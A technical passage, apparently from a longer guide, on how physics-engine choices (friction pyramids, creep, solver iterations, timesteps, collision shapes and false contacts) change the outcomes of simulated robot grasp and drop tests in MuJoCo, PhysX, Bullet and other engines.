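The friction cone's curved surface makes the contact problem nonlinear. Many solvers replace the cone with a pyramid, typically with four sides, so that every limit becomes a linear inequality. A pyramid that encloses the cone allows too much friction in some directions and can make a grasp hold when it should slip, while one that fits inside the cone allows too little and can make a grasp slip when it should hold.

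Le Lidec and colleagues attribute to Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART a linear complementarity formulation that limits friction separately along two perpendicular axes on the surface. The limit on each axis is μ·f_n, the friction coefficient times the normal force. This is correct along either axis, but on the diagonal both components can reach the limit together, and their combined force is then √2 (about 1.41) times the true limit. MotrixSim, the engine that Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built in *GS-Playground* for training robots on realistic images, also limits each axis separately.

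MuJoCo builds its pyramid from four edges that lie on the true cone, so the whole pyramid fits inside. The two friction components then share one budget:

|f_x| + |f_y| ≤ μ·f_n

The limit is again correct along the axes, but on the diagonal it is only 1/√2, or 0.71, times the true one.

If the mug's weight pulls along the diagonal, a real friction coefficient of 0.17 acts like 0.12 in MuJoCo's pyramid, so the light grip drops a mug that a real gripper would hold. In the larger pyramid, a real coefficient of 0.13 acts like 0.18, so the grip holds a mug that a real gripper would drop. Turning the contact axes by 45 degrees removes both errors. MuJoCo's collision code chooses these axes, and users following the modeling guide have to find their orientation in the viewer.

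The pyramid also changes how far things slide. With a coefficient of 0.4, a mug that starts at 0.5 metres a second should stop after 32 millimetres in any direction. On the diagonal, it stops after 23 millimetres with the larger pyramid and 45 millimetres with the smaller one. If the edge of the shelf is 40 millimetres away, the mug slides over it only with the smaller pyramid.

A sliding object can also veer off course. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that maximum dissipation pushes the friction force towards a corner of the pyramid, so friction no longer points directly against the motion. When friction is limited separately along two axes, a mug that starts sliding 10 degrees off one axis soon stops moving along the other and continues parallel to the first. A pyramid with more sides reduces these errors but takes longer to compute.

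In Legged Robotics' *SimBenchmark*, an undated comparison by the developers of RaiSim, ODE and DART failed to simulate slip in certain conditions, while Bullet simulated it very accurately. *SimBenchmark* attributes the failures to the linear complementarity model that ODE and DART use. The tests predate RaiSim's release, and all three engines have changed since.

### Why sliding objects hover

MuJoCo and Drake can keep the round cone, but their convex formulation lifts sliding objects off the surface, as Le Lidec and colleagues found with their bouncing cube. The cause is a term that the formulation leaves out. In the exact problem, a correction named after the mechanician Géry de Saxcé lets a contact point slide without moving away from the surface. Beker and colleagues show that dropping it makes the problem convex but ties sliding to separation. For hard contact, a sliding point that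 still carries a load must then satisfy

g/Δt + v_n = μ·‖v_t‖

where g is the gap, Δt the timestep and v_n the speed at which the surfaces separate. A sliding mug rises until the gap alone satisfies the equation, at the height already described (0.5 millimetres for a 2-millisecond timestep, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 0.5 metres a second). There it still feels the full normal and friction forces.

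MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that an object in their model can start to slip only if it also moves away from the surface somewhat. They call the effect small and undesirable for hard contact but realistic for soft contact, since an object that has sunk into a soft surface should rise a little when pushed sideways. That reasoning applies better to a rubber mat than to a wooden shelf. Le Lidec and colleagues consider it an open question whether this hovering makes the model unsuitable for robotics.

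Half a millimetre of displacement hardly matters on a shelf, but in a gripper the same effect pushes the fingers apart as the mug slips between them. A gripper that holds its fingers at a fixed position will then squeeze harder, which may slow a slip that would continue in reality.

### Why held objects creep

Coulomb's law causes the same difficulty as the rule for hard contact. At zero sliding speed, friction may have any value up to the limit, so a solver can't calculate the force from the speed. One remedy is to make friction proportional to the sliding speed until it reaches the limit. But then an object at rest gets no friction, so a mug in a gripper has to keep sliding slowly for friction to support it. Roboticists call this slow sliding "creep".

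In MuJoCo, creep comes from the same compromise that softens impacts, between the acceleration without contact and a reference acceleration. For friction, the reference has a damping term but no spring term, because MuJoCo doesn't record where the surfaces first stuck together. If one contact point carries the whole weight and the mug moves at a steady speed, this gives a creep speed of

v = g·(1 − d)·T/2

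where g is now the acceleration of gravity, d the impedance and T the time constant. An impedance of 0.95 and the default time constant of 20 milliseconds give 4.9 millimetres a second. Two fingers that share the weight halve this to about 2.5, provided that they are much heavier than the mug. A mug that the arm carries for ten seconds would slide down by about 25 millimetres.

The formula for creep includes neither the friction coefficient nor the grip force. A tester can therefore tell creep from ordinary slip by doubling the grip force, which stops ordinary slip but hardly changes creep.

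The mug's mass does not appear either, so light objects creep too. Jia and colleagues describe the problem mainly for heavy loads, which they say may drift gradually in solvers with softened contacts. They give this as a reason for the strict either-or rule in MotrixSim, their own product, so they have an interest in the claim. But MuJoCo's developers agree that slow slip is part of MuJoCo's model. They keep it because without it nobody could calculate the forces from a recorded motion.

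#### MuJoCo's remedies

To reduce slip, MuJoCo's modeling guide recommends switching from the default pyramidal friction cone to the round (elliptic) one and running the Newton solver with a very small error tolerance. It also recommends raising impratio, which makes friction constraints harder relative to the constraints that keep bodies apart. In the formula above, creep speed is inversely proportional to impratio, so a value of 10 would reduce creep from 2.5 millimetres a second to 0.25. High values work well only with elliptic cones, and they reduce creep but don't eliminate it.

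If that isn't enough, users can turn on the no-slip pass, which runs after the main solver. It updates only the friction forces and ignores the softening that causes creep. According to the guide, one to three iterations usually prevent the slow slip entirely. However, the combined procedure no longer solves a well-defined problem, and MuJoCo's developers have seen it become unstable in models where many contacts interact. For a drop test, a small, known creep may be better than a correction that can disturb the grasp.

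According to the documentation for MuJoCo 3.7.0, the GPU version, MuJoCo Warp, does not support the no-slip pass (MuJoCo). More recent documentation replaces the list of unsupported features with a link to a compatibility table, which users can check for their own release (MuJoCo). MuJoCo Warp raises an error if a model requests an unsupported feature. A team that removes the no-slip setting to run its model on a GPU will see creep that was absent on a CPU.

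Objects can slip from a simulated gripper for reasons other than low friction. In *Stable grasping in Isaac Sim*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that a gripped cube kept slipping even with the static and dynamic friction coefficients set to 10. The user had also changed the timestep and the number of solver iterations. At a coefficient of 10, a total grip of 0.3 newtons should hold a 3-newton object, so low friction is an unlikely explanation. Simulated objects can also stay stuck to a gripper after it opens.

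### Twisting and rolling

Even a perfect friction cone doesn't keep the mug upright if each finger touches it at a single point. Suppose the fingers hold the mug 2 centimetres to one side of its centre of mass. Gravity then applies a torque of about 0.06 newton-metres around the line between the fingertips. Friction at the two contact points has no lever arm around that line, so it can't resist the rotation. The mug swings until its centre of mass hangs below the fingers, and any coffee in it may spill. A real fingertip flattens against the mug, and friction at the edges of this contact patch resists the twist.

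Engines can imitate the patch with torsional friction, a torque that opposes rotation around the normal. MuJoCo's ordinary frictional contacts don't include it, so the modeller has to turn it on. The maximum torque is a torsional coefficient times the normal force, so the coefficient has units of length. For the mug, two fingers pressing with 10 newtons each need a coefficient of at least 3 millimetres.

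MuJoCo's documentation says that users can interpret the torsional friction coefficient, which is a length, as the diameter of the contact patch. Using the diameter itself as the coefficient makes the grip too resistant to twisting. If the pressure is uniform over a round patch of diameter D, the largest torque is μ·f_n·D/3, where μ is the sliding friction coefficient and f_n is the normal force. For a patch 10 millimetres wide and a sliding friction coefficient of 0.5, the torsional coefficient should therefore be about 1.7 millimetres. If a modeller enters 10 millimetres instead, a simulated mug stays level in a grip where the real one would swing.

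With an elliptic cone, the torque and the sideways force also draw on the same capacity:

(‖f_t‖/μ)² + (torque/μ_tor)² ≤ f_n²

where μ_tor is the torsional coefficient. With a friction coefficient of 0.17, supporting the mug's weight takes up so much of each contact's capacity that only about half of the resistance to twisting remains. A grasp that is close to slipping is therefore also easier to twist.

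A model that computes the contact patch, such as Drake's hydroelastic model, needs no torsional coefficient, because friction away from the centre of the patch resists rotation. But if the modeller makes the materials so soft that the patch is too large, the mug becomes too hard to twist. Using several contact points on each finger has a similar effect and takes less computation, but MuJoCo 3.3.1 can return only one point between two flat surfaces unless the user turns on an option for more.

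Rolling friction slows a fallen wine glass or mug as it rolls, because energy goes into deforming the surfaces near the contact. Without rolling friction or air drag, a simulated cylinder rolling on a level table always reaches the edge. MuJoCo's rolling coefficient is also a length, which its documentation relates to the depth of the deformation. With a coefficient of 0.1 millimetres, a thin-walled cylinder 7 centimetres across that starts at 0.1 metres a second stops after about 36 centimetres, so rolling friction can determine whether a glass stays on a kitchen table or falls off and breaks.

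### What one constant coefficient leaves out

A constant friction coefficient stays the same throughout a simulation, although real surfaces don't.

For many pairs of surfaces, starting to slide takes more force than continuing to slide. Suppose the mug has a static coefficient of 0.17 and a sliding coefficient of 0.13, and the arm bumps into the shelf so that the mug starts to slip at 0.1 metres a second. In a simulator that uses 0.17 throughout, friction exceeds the weight and stops the mug after about 3 millimetres. In one that uses 0.13 once the mug is slipping, friction is less than the weight, so the mug speeds up and falls. Both simulations give the same result until the bump. PhysX accepts separate static and sliding coefficients, while MuJoCo has no separate static coefficient. MuJoCo contacts can have different coefficients in two sliding directions, but only if the modeller defines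 the pair of objects explicitly.

Friction also changes over time and from place to place. Finger pads wear smooth or collect dust, so the thousandth grasp may have less grip than the first. Condensation or a trace of washing-up liquid can leave a film on a mug, perhaps on only one side. The friction of many materials also varies with sliding speed. A coefficient fitted to recorded motion, such as that of a tossed cube, is an average for those surfaces in the condition they were in during the recording.

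Domain randomization can cover part of this variation by drawing a new friction coefficient for each trial. The result is a drop rate instead of a single yes or no, but its accuracy depends on the chosen range. For the light grip on the empty mug, a range of 0.5 to 1 produces no drops, while a range of 0.1 to 0.2 produces drops about half the time. Drawing one value per trial also omits changes in friction within a trial, including the decrease when sliding begins.

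### Simulated friction against a real sensor

One way to check simulated friction is to compare the simulated sideways force with the force measured by a real touch sensor. In *ViTacLab*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for a method that simulates touch on top of PhysX. They argue that fast touch simulators calculate their readings from the depth of overlap and the sliding speed, and so have little basis for computing friction where the surfaces stick and the speed is almost zero. A mug held securely in a gripper is in this situation.

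The method divides the contact patch into sliding and sticking regions. In the sliding region, it scales the predicted friction to match the forces that PhysX computed at its contact points and limits the result by Coulomb's law. In the sticking region, it spreads PhysX's friction forces smoothly between the points. It then adjusts the friction across both regions so that the total force and torque match PhysX's.

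In tests where a real sensor slid along a surface, the typical error in the sideways force fell from 1.85 to 0.53 newtons. The original error was larger than the entire load on each finger holding the empty mug, which is about 1.5 newtons. When a finger presses with 10 newtons, the remaining error is equivalent to an error of about 0.05 in the friction coefficient. That is more than the 0.04 difference between the mug that stays in the light grip and the one that falls.

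These tests measured force, so they don't establish whether the simulator predicts when a grasp will start to slip or how often an object will fall. The final adjustment also ties the total force to PhysX, so an error in PhysX's total would carry over. In their simulated tasks, You and colleagues used friction coefficients from 0.5 to 2, and they caution that these settings don't show how robust the results are. At a coefficient of 0.5, two fingers need to press with only about 3 newtons each to hold the empty mug, so success with the 10-newton grip would be little evidence that it could hold a mug whose glaze has a coefficient of 0.13.

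## How timestep and solver settings change the outcome

The timestep, the number of solver iterations and the rule for updating positions often affect whether a simulated mug falls. They ought not to, because they are part of the calculation and, unlike mass or the friction coefficient, don't describe the mug. Apart from any problems with the contact model itself, the engine may take steps that are too long, the solver may stop before it has found the forces, and the integrator, the rule that turns forces into new velocities and positions, may add errors of its own.

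### What happens between two steps

An engine checks for contacts once per timestep. A body approaching at speed v moves v·Δt between checks, so it can sink that far into another body before the engine detects the contact. A glass that falls from a 75-centimetre table lands at about 3.8 metres a second, so with 2-millisecond steps it can sink nearly 8 millimetres into the floor. If the combined thickness of two bodies is less than the distance covered in one step, they can pass through each other without overlapping at any check, an error known as tunnelling.

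Abuelsamen points out that this overlap arises in engines that restrict only the velocity at a contact. Engines can avoid it by restricting the gap at the end of the step, a method game developers call speculative contact. The engine creates the contact before the surfaces meet and lets the body cover only the remaining gap. This works only if the engine searches far enough ahead. With a search margin of 5 millimetres and 2-millisecond steps, it detects every body slower than 2.5 metres a second. The falling glass is faster, so the engine must widen the margin for fast bodies to be sure of detecting it. Speculative contact can also stop a body that would have just missed an edge, because the engine treats the nearby surface as a plane that continues past the edge.

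A fixed timestep is most likely to be too long during accidents. Kurtz and Castro (2025) note in *CENIC* that dropped objects and failed grasps cause faster motion than the user expected when choosing the step. In their demonstration, a robot drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then empties the bin onto a thin-wire dish rack. Fixed-step methods let objects pass through one another, made them rattle and produced unstable contact forces. If a tester picks the longest step at which the robot still puts the dishes away correctly, that step may be too long for the more important trials, in which something goes wrong.

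### Why solvers struggle with grasps

Projected Gauss-Seidel, the method that Bullet and PhysX commonly use, corrects one contact at a time. This works quickly if a force at one contact mainly affects the motion at that contact, so that the matrix linking forces to motions is diagonally dominant, but a grasp does not meet this condition.

Suppose two fingers, each with an effective mass M, squeeze an object of mass m. Extra force at one finger changes the relative speed there in proportion to 1/m + 1/M, and it changes the relative speed at the other finger in proportion to 1/m. If the object is much lighter than the fingers, the two effects are almost equal, so each correction at one contact nearly undoes the previous correction at the other. Every sweep through the two contacts multiplies the remaining error by

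1/(1 + m/M)²

If each finger has an effective mass of 3 kilograms, which is plausible counting the inertia of the arm and motors behind it, reducing the error to 1% takes the following number of sweeps.

| Object | Sweeps to reach 1% error | Error left after 10 sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg pot | 4 | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.3 kg mug | 25 | 15% |
| 0.06 kg egg | 117 | 67% |

The error in the squeezing force disappears slowly. If the solver starts from zero and stops after ten sweeps, the egg is gripped with only about a third of the force that the motors supply. Since the friction limit is proportional to the grip force, the egg may slip even though nothing about the egg or the gripper would cause it to.

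Ten sweeps is a realistic number, since 2015 versions of Bullet defaulted to 10 iterations and those of ODE to 20. Most engines reduce the problem by warm-starting, which means starting each step with the forces from the previous one, so that a steady grip builds up over many steps. Jia and colleagues report that for stable stacks of objects, warm-starting typically cuts the iterations needed from over 50 to fewer than 10. It helps less when the load changes suddenly, such as when the held object hits a shelf, because the old forces are then a poor guess.

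A grasp also has more contact points than it needs, so more than one combination of contact forces can hold the object. The solver returns the first combination it reaches, which explains the forces described earlier that stretch a resting cube without moving it. When Le Lidec and colleagues pulled their cube until it slid, these forces disappeared with projected Gauss-Seidel but remained with RaiSim's method, although both solve the contacts one at a time. ADMM, which solves all the contacts together, never produced them.

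The same group tested the effect of mass by placing a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. The contact-by-contact methods reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without converging and produced unrealistic motion. ADMM and Newton's method, which treat the contacts jointly, handled the test successfully. A mass ratio of a million would not occur in a kitchen, but the contact-by-contact methods became more accurate only as the ratio approached one, so smaller differences in mass also reduce their accuracy, though by less.

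In Le Lidec and colleagues' simulations of a four-legged robot, the choice of solver and contact model hardly affected the robot's speed on flat ground with good grip. On bumpy, slippery ground, the speed did depend on that choice, and the projected Gauss-Seidel solver sometimes hit its iteration limit.

MuJoCo's default solver is a Newton method, and the engine can test whether the solver has converged. With soft contacts, MuJoCo can calculate exactly which forces would produce a given acceleration. If the user turns on the fwdinv flag, the engine makes this calculation after every step and compares the result with the solver's forces. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a discrepancy means that the solver isn't converging well.

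### How the integrator adds errors

The simplest integrators calculate forces from the speeds at the start of a step and hold those forces constant until the step ends, which causes errors when a force changes quickly with speed. Suppose a finger's motor resists movement strongly enough to remove 95% of the finger's speed within one 2-millisecond step. The braking force at the start of the step would remove three times the finger's speed if it lasted the whole step. An integrator that holds it constant therefore reverses the finger and doubles its speed, then does the same in the next step. With somewhat weaker braking, the finger reverses at every step but gradually settles, which causes a trembling contact force.

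An implicit integrator uses the force at the end of the step. In this example, it leaves the finger with 25% of its speed instead of the correct 5%. Because the simulation remains stable, this error is easier to miss than an instability would be.

MuJoCo's Euler integrator treats only joint damping implicitly. Its implicitfast integrator also treats motors and tendons implicitly, with a similar amount of computation. MuJoCo's developers recommend implicitfast for most models and keep Euler for compatibility with older models.

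More elaborate integrators help less with contact than with smooth motion. The Runge-Kutta method evaluates the forces four times per step and can be orders of magnitude more accurate than Euler when motion is smooth. However, its formulas assume that velocities change continuously, but velocities jump during contact.

### The longest step that keeps a grasp

The best-known measurement of these effects is from 2015, when Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. For the grasping test, they modeled a robot arm and hand with 35 joints, resembling the Shadow Hand, used springs to clench its fingers around a capsule, and then swung the arm about. They repeated the simulation with timesteps from 1/64 of a millisecond to 32 milliseconds, doubling each time, and recorded the longest step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end. They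 excluded Havok from this test because they couldn't get a working finger controller for it.

| Engine | Longest step that kept the capsule | Steps per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | 32,000 |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | 4,000 |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 500 |
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | about 63 |

The longest and shortest timesteps differ by a factor of 512. All four engines kept the capsule in the hand when the timesteps were short enough, so their results agreed. Erez and colleagues say that with longer timesteps, the engines in effect simulated a different physics model, in which the hand can't hold the object.

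Erez and colleagues disclosed that they developed MuJoCo, and they left open whether someone could tune the other engines to do better. According to their appendix, MuJoCo's finger controllers used implicit damping, while the controllers the team wrote for ODE and Bullet held the damping force constant over each step. Part of the factor of 512 may therefore come from the integration of the finger springs rather than from the contacts. This is probably not the larger part for ODE, because Erez and colleagues expected ODE to have trouble grasping at steps above 1 millisecond even with implicit damping. All these engines have changed a great deal since, so the ranking is out of date, but the finding that a grasp can fail purely because of the timestep still holds.

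The study also introduced a way to measure numerical error without knowing the right answer. Each engine first produces its own reference by running with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. The testers then restart the engine from points along the reference with a longer step and measure how far it strays within a short interval. The intervals have to be short because, after a collision, two runs can differ widely and both be physically possible. By this measure, MuJoCo was the most consistent engine, and PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. A consistent engine can still have the wrong friction or stiffness, because its reference contains the same mistake.

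### A firm grasp with meaningless forces

Keeping hold of an object is a weak test of a simulator's accuracy. In 2026, Jia and colleagues simulated a Franka Panda gripper that lifted a 64-gram cube and held it still. While the cube is still, the total upward friction from the two fingers should equal its weight, 0.63 newtons. They ran MuJoCo with two of its integrators, Euler and implicitfast, using the same model, timestep and movements, and compared both with their own engine, MotrixSim.

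| Engine and integrator | Average error in the supporting force | Variation in the cube's height | Cube held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler | 1,740 mN | 0.230 mm | Yes |
| MuJoCo, implicitfast | 0.039 mN | 0.190 mm | Yes |
| MotrixSim | 0.039 mN | 0.045 mm | Yes |

With Euler, the average error was almost three times the cube's weight. The force swung rapidly up and down, but the swings largely cancelled out, so the cube barely moved. Its height varied by only 0.04 millimetres more than with implicitfast, so the problem wouldn't show up in a success rate or a video. A damage model that used the finger forces would be basing its scores on noise. Jia and colleagues don't trace the cause, but Euler's handling of the motor forces is a likely one, since that is one of the main differences between the two integrators.

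Accurate forces didn't guarantee a correct outcome either. The team set the friction coefficient close to 0.09, the lowest value at which the cube should stay in the gripper, and tested the grip for five seconds. With the coefficient 2% above that limit, MuJoCo dropped the cube after 0.08 seconds with Euler and after 2 seconds with implicitfast. Even at 10% above, MuJoCo didn't hold the cube for the full five seconds with either integrator, while MotrixSim did. The creep and the friction pyramid described in the previous section could both explain this. The difference matters little for most tests, because nobody knows a real friction coefficient to within 10%.

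A rougher test is harder to interpret. The simulated gripper shook a cube, a ball and a bottle at random, with 30 trials for each.

| Engine | Kept hold, 2 ms steps | Kept hold, 10 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| MuJoCo, implicit with no-slip pass | 4 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Isaac Sim | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Genesis | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
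| MotrixSim on a CPU | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| MotrixSim on a GPU | 90 of 90 | 74 of 90 |

Jia and colleagues didn't shake a real gripper, so nobody knows whether the right number is 90, 60 or 0. They present the perfect score as a sign of robustness, but a simulator that never drops anything is the most dangerous kind for a drop test. MuJoCo Warp dropped fewer objects with longer timesteps, which shows that longer steps don't always make a simulation more pessimistic.

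### Small changes at the start

Even with good settings, the outcome of a single trial can depend on tiny details. In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) pushed a simulated cube across flat ground in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE. They varied the strength and direction of the push and recorded which face ended up on top. If the outcome changes smoothly with the push, a map of the results should consist of large, regular regions, one for each face.

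Below about 50 newtons, the maps mostly looked like that. Above it, they broke up into small patches, so that a slightly stronger push or a slightly different angle turned up a different face. Chung and Pollard attribute this to the cube leaving the ground, after which its motion depends on exactly how it lands. That does not explain some of the other irregularities. In Bullet, one push left the cube balanced on an edge. In a separate test, ODE's cube rolled over twice on a 21-degree slope when it should have rolled over once.

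The researchers tuned each engine on the slope test, which has a known mathematical answer, before running the pushing test. MuJoCo matched the answer best overall with weak contact damping, but the same setting made its cube bounce and its map irregular. Stronger damping made the map much cleaner but the match worse. Tuning an engine on one kind of motion may therefore make it worse at simulating another.

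The choice of solver mattered too. Bullet gave different results with two solvers that its documentation describes as versions of the same method. With a third solver, Dantzig, it behaved much like DART, another engine that uses Dantzig.

Real cubes also land unpredictably, so a regular map may not be realistic. A safety test therefore needs many slightly different tumbles.

### Identical inputs, different results

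On a GPU, a simulation can differ from one run to the next even if nothing has changed. Computers round every sum, so the order of addition can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1000 if added from left to right but 1010 if the two fours are added first. A GPU adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. The resulting differences are tiny until a collision amplifies them.

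Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, tested seven GPU-based simulators, including Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, Genesis and MuJoCo Warp. In one scene, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes. The team ran 16 copies of the scene side by side and repeated this ten times, always from the same starting state. Results varied significantly both between runs and between copies within a run, though the extent depended on the simulator. Simulations of soft objects can also vary. In *PhysLDM* (2026), a soft tennis racket was dropped on the ground in five runs on one GPU, and the outcomes differed greatly even though the inputs were identical to the last byte. The paper attributes the differences to rounding errors that the racket's chaotic motion amplifies.

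Developers can make a simulator repeatable by giving up some speed or flexibility. *GzDRL* (2026) adds repeatable stepping to the Gazebo simulator, and five training runs with the same random seed then produced matching learning curves. Repeatability lets developers replay an accident and find its cause, but it doesn't make the result more accurate, because the same errors recur in every run.

### Settings that papers leave out

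Readers often can't judge how these settings affected a published result, because the settings aren't reported. Abuelsamen found no paper that introduces an engine and states its default timestep, and found sources giving the number of solver iterations for only four engines. The Isaac Lab paper doesn't give the timestep, the number of solver iterations or the number of physics steps per robot command for any task. An exception is Isaac Gym, whose simulated Shadow Hand runs at 120 physics steps a second, or 8.3 milliseconds per step, which is long for a grasp.

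The omitted settings can determine whether training succeeds. When Jia and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk in Isaac Lab, training with one physics step per command was fast but never reached a competitive score, while training with four steps did.

### Letting the engine choose the step

Mechanical engineers have long used software that adjusts the step by itself. At each step, it computes the next state in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and takes the difference e as an estimate of the error. If e exceeds the tolerance ε that the user has set, the software rejects the step and tries again with

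Δt_new = Δt·(ε/e)^(1/p)

where p describes how fast the error shrinks with the step. If p is 2 and the error is 16 times too large, the next attempt uses a quarter of the step. A dropped glass then automatically gets short steps around the impact and long ones while it falls.

Roboticists have rarely used this approach because stiff contacts force the steps to become extremely short. Kurtz and Castro combine it with the convex contact theory behind Drake's newer solvers, which keeps the contact problem solvable at any step length. They report that their integrator, CENIC, ran the dish-rack scene at more than three times real-time speed without objects rattling or passing through each other. CENIC also stops sliding objects from hovering and handles static and sliding friction separately. Error control ensures that the engine solves its equations accurately, but the peak force will still be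 wrong if the user enters a stiffness that is a thousand times too low.

MuJoCo's discrete integrator, introduced above, instead prevents instability at long steps. Unlike MuJoCo's other integrators, it accounts for upcoming changes in position as well as speed, so stiff springs and position-controlled motors remain stable at far longer steps than before. The drawback is extra damping, which grows with the step. The option is still experimental, and some combinations with soft objects raise an error. In safety tests, its stability also removes one warning that the step is too long, because the simulation can't blow up.

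### A check that testers can run

Whatever the engine, a tester can find out whether the numerical settings decide the verdict by changing them and running the test again.

| Change | What to keep the same | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the timestep, then halve it again | Rate of robot commands; contact stiffness and damping | Late contacts, integration errors |
| Double the solver iterations and tighten the tolerance | Timestep | Forces that haven't converged |
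| Switch to another integrator | Timestep | Trembling or overdamped forces |
| Shift the starting positions by as much as they vary in reality | Everything else | Outcomes that depend on one sequence of contacts |

The second column needs care because some engines tie the contact model to the timestep, so changing the timestep also changes the simulated physics. If a modeller sets a time constant of 1 millisecond in MuJoCo with a 2-millisecond step, the engine by default uses 4 milliseconds instead. Halving the step then halves that time constant and makes the contact four times as stiff. Bullet's error reduction parameter sets the fraction of overlap the engine removes per step, so halving the step makes it remove overlap twice as fast.

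The comparison should cover both the verdict and the quantity it is based on. Jia and colleagues' cube would have passed a check limited to whether the gripper held it. The check is designed to reject a peak force from hard contact, such as the landing mug's, which doubled each time the timestep was halved. In such cases the tester should base the verdict on impact speed or impulse.

Comparing failure rates between two settings takes many trials. With 400 trials per setting and a drop rate of 5%, chance alone can produce a difference of 3 percentage points. To detect smaller effects, the tester has to run more trials or, if the engine gives repeatable results, use the same starting positions for both settings and count how many individual outcomes change.

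If the verdict stays the same under all four changes, it doesn't depend on the numerical settings. It can still be wrong, because these changes won't reveal errors such as a friction coefficient that is too high. If the verdict changes, the trend shows whether the timestep is short enough. If the drop rate falls from 12% to 6% and then to 5% as the step shrinks, it is settling, and about 5% is a reasonable estimate of what the model predicts. If it falls from 12% to 6% and then to 3%, even the shortest step is too long, and the tester can't report a drop rate yet.

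## False contacts that decide test results

Physics engines sometimes report a collision between two objects that aren't touching. The resulting force can throw an object out of a container after the policy has correctly placed it there, so the test records a failure. An object can also stay stuck to a gripper that has let go of it.

### The shape that collides

The simulated camera renders an object's visual mesh for the policy, while the engine detects contacts using the simpler collision shape. Most engines mainly use convex collision shapes because there are fast methods for finding the closest points between them.

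A physics engine may fill in a hollow object without warning unless the modeller splits the object into convex pieces. In *I2CD*, Wang, Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues (2026) loaded detailed meshes of 127 objects, generated from images by an AI model, into four simulators. By default, MuJoCo, PyBullet and Isaac Sim replaced each mesh with a single convex hull, and only Isaac Sim logged a warning. The hull matched the mesh poorly for about 60% of the objects. Genesis, the fourth simulator, split some objects into convex pieces but did not match more of the 127 meshes well.

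Wang and colleagues had a real arm pick objects from a table crowded with 20 of them, following motions planned with simulated collision shapes. The arm succeeded in only 5 of 100 trials with single convex hulls, because the hulls filled gaps that the gripper needed, and in 90 of 100 with convex pieces from a standard decomposition tool. The researchers were testing their own way of generating convex pieces, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. As *Empart* (2025) points out, a hull may be good enough if the robot only has to avoid an object, but handling the object takes more detail where the contacts occur.

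The collision shape also affects what a policy learns. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-IKEA* that the collision shapes of simulated drawer handles often have no hole for a finger. A policy trained with these shapes learned to pinch the handle and pull, while one trained with accurate shapes learned to hook a finger through it. On the stiffest drawers, human operators controlling the simulated gripper opened every one with a loop-shaped handle, while methods that relied on friction succeeded in at most 11% of attempts.

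Some engines can also use non-convex shapes, for example through a signed distance field, a grid of distances to the nearest surface that are negative inside the object. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* warns that the grid may misrepresent walls thinner than about two cells. At the recommended resolution of around 250 cells, a box 50 centimetres long has 2-millimetre cells, so walls thinner than about 4 millimetres are at risk. PyBullet can use the exact mesh, but Wang and colleagues found that it then registers no contacts between two moving objects, so one mug would pass through another.

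Quality checks don't always catch these differences. One check in *RFW-W* (2026) limits the 95th percentile of the distance between the visual and collision surfaces to 2 centimetres. A mug whose hull closes its mouth could pass, since the hull is only a wall's thickness from most of the mug's inner surface.

### How an engine removes an overlap

When an engine detects an overlap, it has to push the two bodies apart, a step called depenetration. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies created overlapping may "explode", because PhysX tries to remove the overlap in a single timestep. The separation speed is then roughly the depth of the overlap divided by the timestep, so a 21.5-millimetre overlap and a 4-millisecond timestep give 5.4 metres a second. Halving the timestep doubles this speed, even though it reduces most of the errors described in the previous section.

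MuJoCo and Bullet remove an overlap over several steps. PhysX users can set a maximum depenetration velocity. With a limit of 1 metre a second, removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap takes at least six 4-millisecond steps.

### A can thrown out of its basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false contacts decide test results. Its tool, SimuGuard, runs alongside a benchmark's evaluation, records every physics step and flags contact artifacts. A contact artifact is motion that starts at a simulated contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for.

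Their main example comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with 4-millisecond steps. The policy, LingBot-VA, predicts future video along with the robot's actions. The robot placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. Although no part of the robot was touching the can, its speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second within one physics step, and it flew out of the basket. A real can would have to fall about 25 metres without air drag to reach that speed. The jump happened between two video frames, so nobody watching the recording could tell what caused it.

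Most failures of this kind occurred in five tasks that involve placing objects in baskets or stacking bowls. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. A second policy, HyVLA, had artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the five tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six others. An artifact doesn't always lead to failure, since 19 of LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks also contained one. Sixteen of these involved the can, which sometimes landed back in the basket.

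The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though the script has access to the exact position of every object. RoboTwin runs a demonstration before each trial and skips the starting arrangement if the demonstration fails. In the can task it skipped 22 arrangements, and 16 of the failed demonstrations contained an artifact. Thirteen of those 16 succeeded when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with a limit on the separation speed. The artifacts therefore also influence which arrangements the policy is tested on.

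### A fixed threshold in PhysX

For the 99 artifacts in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket, but the can had moved less than 1 millimetre during the step. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two convex pieces involved were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began.

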